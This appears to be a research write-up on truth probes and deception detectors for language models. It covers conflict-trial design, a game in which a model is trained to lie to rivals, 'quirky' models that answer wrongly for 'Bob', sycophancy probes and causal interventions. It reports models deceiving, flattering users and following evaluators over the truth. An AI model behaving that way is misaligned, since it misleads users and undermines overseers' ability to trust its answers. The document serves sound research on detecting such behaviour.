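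On concordant trials, each claim gets the same label whether it is labeled by its truth or by whether the evaluator would accept it. Training on either set of labels therefore produces the same probe, however many examples there are. A probe that tracks only the evaluator's verdict can score well on a mostly concordant test set, as can a model whose answers follow the evaluator. The experimenter should score the probe on conflict trials alone, where such a probe will get every claim's truth wrong.

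Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game. A model is given a secret bit in its prompt, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is rewarded for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The true bit and the rewarded answer are therefore the same on ally trials and opposite on rival trials. If a probe trained only on ally trials has an AUROC of $a$ for the true bit on rival trials, its AUROC for the rewarded answer on those trials must be $1-a$.

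After training, a version of Gemma 2 9B lied to the rival on every test trial. Probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, but probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit could still be decoded, so the low score didn't mean that the model had stopped representing the truth. The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels.

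Concordant training can also produce a probe that tracks the truth. Two other models learned to give rivals one fixed answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. An experimenter can't predict from the training labels which kind of probe will result.

Retraining the probe for each condition can also make a change in the probe look like a change in the model. When Jayabahu varied the instructions to one Llama model, retrained probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one set of instructions, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. Comparisons between prompts or checkpoints should therefore include a fixed probe.

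### Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) based an experiment on conflict trials in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob".

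Bob's mistakes follow rules that a model can learn, as do those of the engineer who overlooks a certain kind of bug. When checking addition, he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he marks 341 + 225 = 666 as true and the correct sum, 341 + 225 = 566, as false. When judging whether a review is positive, he looks for words from a list of positive words.

The main test had four steps:

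1. Take the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt.
2. Train a probe on the model's activations to predict the correct answers.
3. Apply the same probe to the hardest quarter of the questions, with Bob in the prompt.
4. Compare its scores with the truth.

The probe's training data includes neither Bob nor hard questions. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks the answers as Alice would, so it follows the truth even while the model gives Bob's answers. An AUROC of 0 means it ranks them as Bob would. An AUROC of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the probe may detect no useful signal or may follow Alice on some questions and Bob on others.

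Mallen and colleagues restricted the scoring to disagreements when they trained probes on Alice's questions of all difficulties and tested them on Bob's. Probes on the middle layers mostly continued to predict Alice's answers. For the transfer from easy to hard questions, they scored all of Bob's hard questions, including those on which the two agree. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers therefore had an average AUROC of 0.53 for the truth, instead of 0. A probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts reached 0.87, and the best method in the main test reached 0.79. The share of the gap it recovered was

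$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53} \approx 0.76,$$

or 75% before rounding. When the difficulty of the questions didn't change, the best method recovered 89%.

The choice of layer matters because probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose performance above chance was within 5% of the best layer's on questions like those used in training. They could apply this rule without knowing the answers to Bob's questions. Trying every layer on the conflict trials and reporting the best one would require the answers that the probe was supposed to supply.

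Avoiding labels altogether was less successful. One method looks for a direction in which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to 1. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions.

### What a quirky model can prove

A quirky model is a model organism, so the experimenter knows what a successful method should find. The models trained to please particular authorities served the same purpose in testing the method that changes beliefs about graders. The results for Alice and Bob show that a probe can recover correct answers while a model gives systematically wrong ones, even when nobody has labelled any of the wrong answers. The failures on later layers show that a probe can do well on trusted questions without tracking the truth.

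A naturally trained model may have different internal representations. Mallen and colleagues taught their models both the correct answers and Bob's, with the name in the prompt indicating which to give. A model trained only on an engineer's verdicts was never taught when to report the truth. It may predict the engineer's verdict on every snippet, including the easy ones, and a probe trained on the easy snippets might then learn to read that prediction instead of the truth. The report on eliciting latent knowledge describes the same risk with its human simulator. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a model that always uses a mechanism that fails to track the truth but produces errors only where people can't check.

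A probe may also miss a model that shares its evaluator's mistaken belief. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a probe that measures whether a model believes it is being honest rather than whether its behaviour is helpful. If the model has learned the engineer's faulty rule and no longer detects the bug, there may be no hidden disagreement for any probe to find.

### How far truth probes transfer

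*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests whether one direction can represent truth in many settings. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind generally worked well on the others. But the same probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

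For sycophancy, they used the matched pairs in which the model either switched to a user's answer or kept its own. When it kept its own, the user had endorsed that same answer. The model therefore agreed with the user in both cases, so detecting agreement could not distinguish them.

A probe trained on these pairs classified similar pairs almost perfectly, so the activations differ in some way between the two cases. But that difference may not be the model's recognition of its own lie. The user disagreed with the model's original answer in every sycophantic example and agreed with it in every honest one, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting disagreement. Adding cases in which the user disagreed and the model kept its answer would separate the two explanations.

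The researchers also asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then went against the user's expectation, so the researchers labelled it a lie. On these examples, a probe that followed literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that followed the user's expectation would have an AUROC of 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements again scored close to 0.5, so they followed neither consistently.

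A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. The poor transfer therefore shows that training on ordinary statements fails to find a shared direction, not that none exists. This result is of limited help with a new kind of false answer, because the successful probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind it was tested on.

Training a raw model to be an assistant seems to make it harder for probes to transfer. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the raw versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But the comparison doesn't show that the change affects behaviour, and in two Qwen models the change appeared only with a different setting for training the probe.

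Even a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may detect whether the model judges an answer correct, not whether it is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, selected cases where the model misjudged its own answer. The probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The model's own judgment may be more useful than correctness for deciding whether an answer was honest. But the model also learned to produce that judgment for evaluators, so it should also be tested on conflict trials.

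### Larger models and more labels

A weak result might only mean that the model was small or that there were too few labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured both effects on 20 models from five families, none of them trained as an assistant. The six tasks included judging truth and detecting sycophancy, and the number of labels ranged from 32 to a million.

They define probe error as $1-\text{AUROC}$. For truth in the Qwen2.5 family, the error with a million labels was roughly

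$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. Doubling the size cuts the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest needed about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, and the largest needed about 240. Error fell with size in the same general way on all six tasks, though at different rates.

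The sycophancy task holds agreement constant. A user states a claim, the assistant replies "Yes, that's right", and only the truth of the claim varies. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar precaution. In 29% of its examples labelled as honest, the assistant agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that detected only agreement would misclassify those examples.

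In terms of the two-by-two design, Wu and Wei keep the user's belief fixed and vary the truth, so their probes must detect something other than the user's opinion. But Wu and Wei wrote the replies themselves, so a probe can succeed even if the model never deferred to the user.

Each false claim swaps in an answer that is true of somebody else, and none was selected because a typical evaluator would accept it. One makes an Indian politician a member of the Nazi party, which most evaluators would reject. The probes' error falls as models get larger, which shows that false claims are easier to detect in larger models. It doesn't show whether the probes track truth or what a well-informed person would accept, and more labels of this kind wouldn't settle that question.

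### Finding examples with trustworthy labels

A deception detector is a method, often a probe, for recognizing when an AI is trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

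Some apparently deceptive behaviour may just be a learned reaction. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. We could test this by checking whether the dog stops when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, the name "Bob" may simply trigger a different rule in the quirky models.

In other cases, the model may be playing a role. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts it as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and, after a breach, has to tell the President whether the facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and gaze, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

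A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, the claim was false but honest. A researcher who compared it with Gemini's answer in a neutral conversation would wrongly label it a lie.

They consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false, whatever its intentions, but they would still have to establish what it knows. They could use cases in which the model writes down its plan to deceive. Such cases are usually easy to label, but a detector tested only on them may be detecting the written plan. Fine-tuning can give a model a known belief, but the experimenter then has to check that the belief took hold. Researchers also can't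 assume that a detector that works on simple lies will work on strategic ones, because testing that requires the missing examples of strategic lies.

Researchers can also test models whose false answers they did not create. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests truth probes and other methods on censored Chinese models, which avoids the need for an artificial trigger such as "Bob". Researchers still have to show that a model knows the fact it leaves out, and a censored answer may also be a learned reaction.

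The problem is less severe when the question is whether an answer follows the truth or an evaluator, because that question doesn't depend on intent. For each conflict trial, the experimenter needs the true answer and the evaluator's answer, and can establish both without looking inside the model. A probe scored against these labels can fail clearly. If it succeeds, the experimenter may say that the model's activations contain the truth, but calling the wrong answer a lie requires the evidence about belief that Smith and colleagues find hard to obtain.

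### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read information that doesn't affect the model's answer. In the game with allies and rivals, the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may only be reading the model's copy of it. To show that a representation affects the answer, an experimenter has to change the representation and see whether the answer changes.

Mallen and colleagues did this by reflecting activations across the middle of a probe's direction. With $\mu$ as the average activation and $w$ as the direction, scaled to length 1,

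$$h' = h - 2\big[(h-\mu)\cdot w\big]\,w.$$

An activation two units above average in that direction ends up two units below it, and nothing else changes. Directions found by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones affected the answers much more than those found by logistic regression. But the effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where probes had detected truth most accurately. Mallen and colleagues suggest that errors may build up in the layers after the change, so a small effect there doesn't rule out that the model uses the direction.

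*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes an experiment in which researchers added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it considered 1,024 factual questions, then measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised this difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction, which had worked as a probe across all the datasets, lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, but they show that the best direction for detecting falsehood need not make answers more truthful.

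To distinguish truth-tracking from evaluator-tracking, an experimenter would need two directions, one for the truth and one for the evaluator's expected verdict. Training both on all four cells of the two-by-two design would keep the labels apart. The experimenter could then take two snippets that the engineer would approve, one sound and one with a subtle bug, and give the buggy one the sound one's value in the truth direction:

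$$h' = h_{\text{bug}} + \big[(h_{\text{sound}}-h_{\text{bug}})\cdot w\big]\,w.$$

Using a value from a real snippet keeps the change within the model's normal range in that direction. The same kind of swap for the evaluator's verdict would use two buggy snippets, one the engineer would approve and one the engineer would reject.

| Value replaced while the model reviews the subtle bug | If the answer follows the truth | If the answer follows the evaluator |
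|---|---|---|
| Truth, taken from sound code | Changes from "incorrect" to "correct" | Stays "correct" |
| Evaluator's verdict, taken from an obvious bug | Stays "incorrect" | Changes from "correct" to "incorrect" |

Swaps of the same size in random directions would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. The experimenter should therefore repeat the truth swap while the model looks for an input that makes the buggy function fail. If the swap stops the model from finding one but it still approves the code, the model uses that representation to find the bug but not to judge the code.
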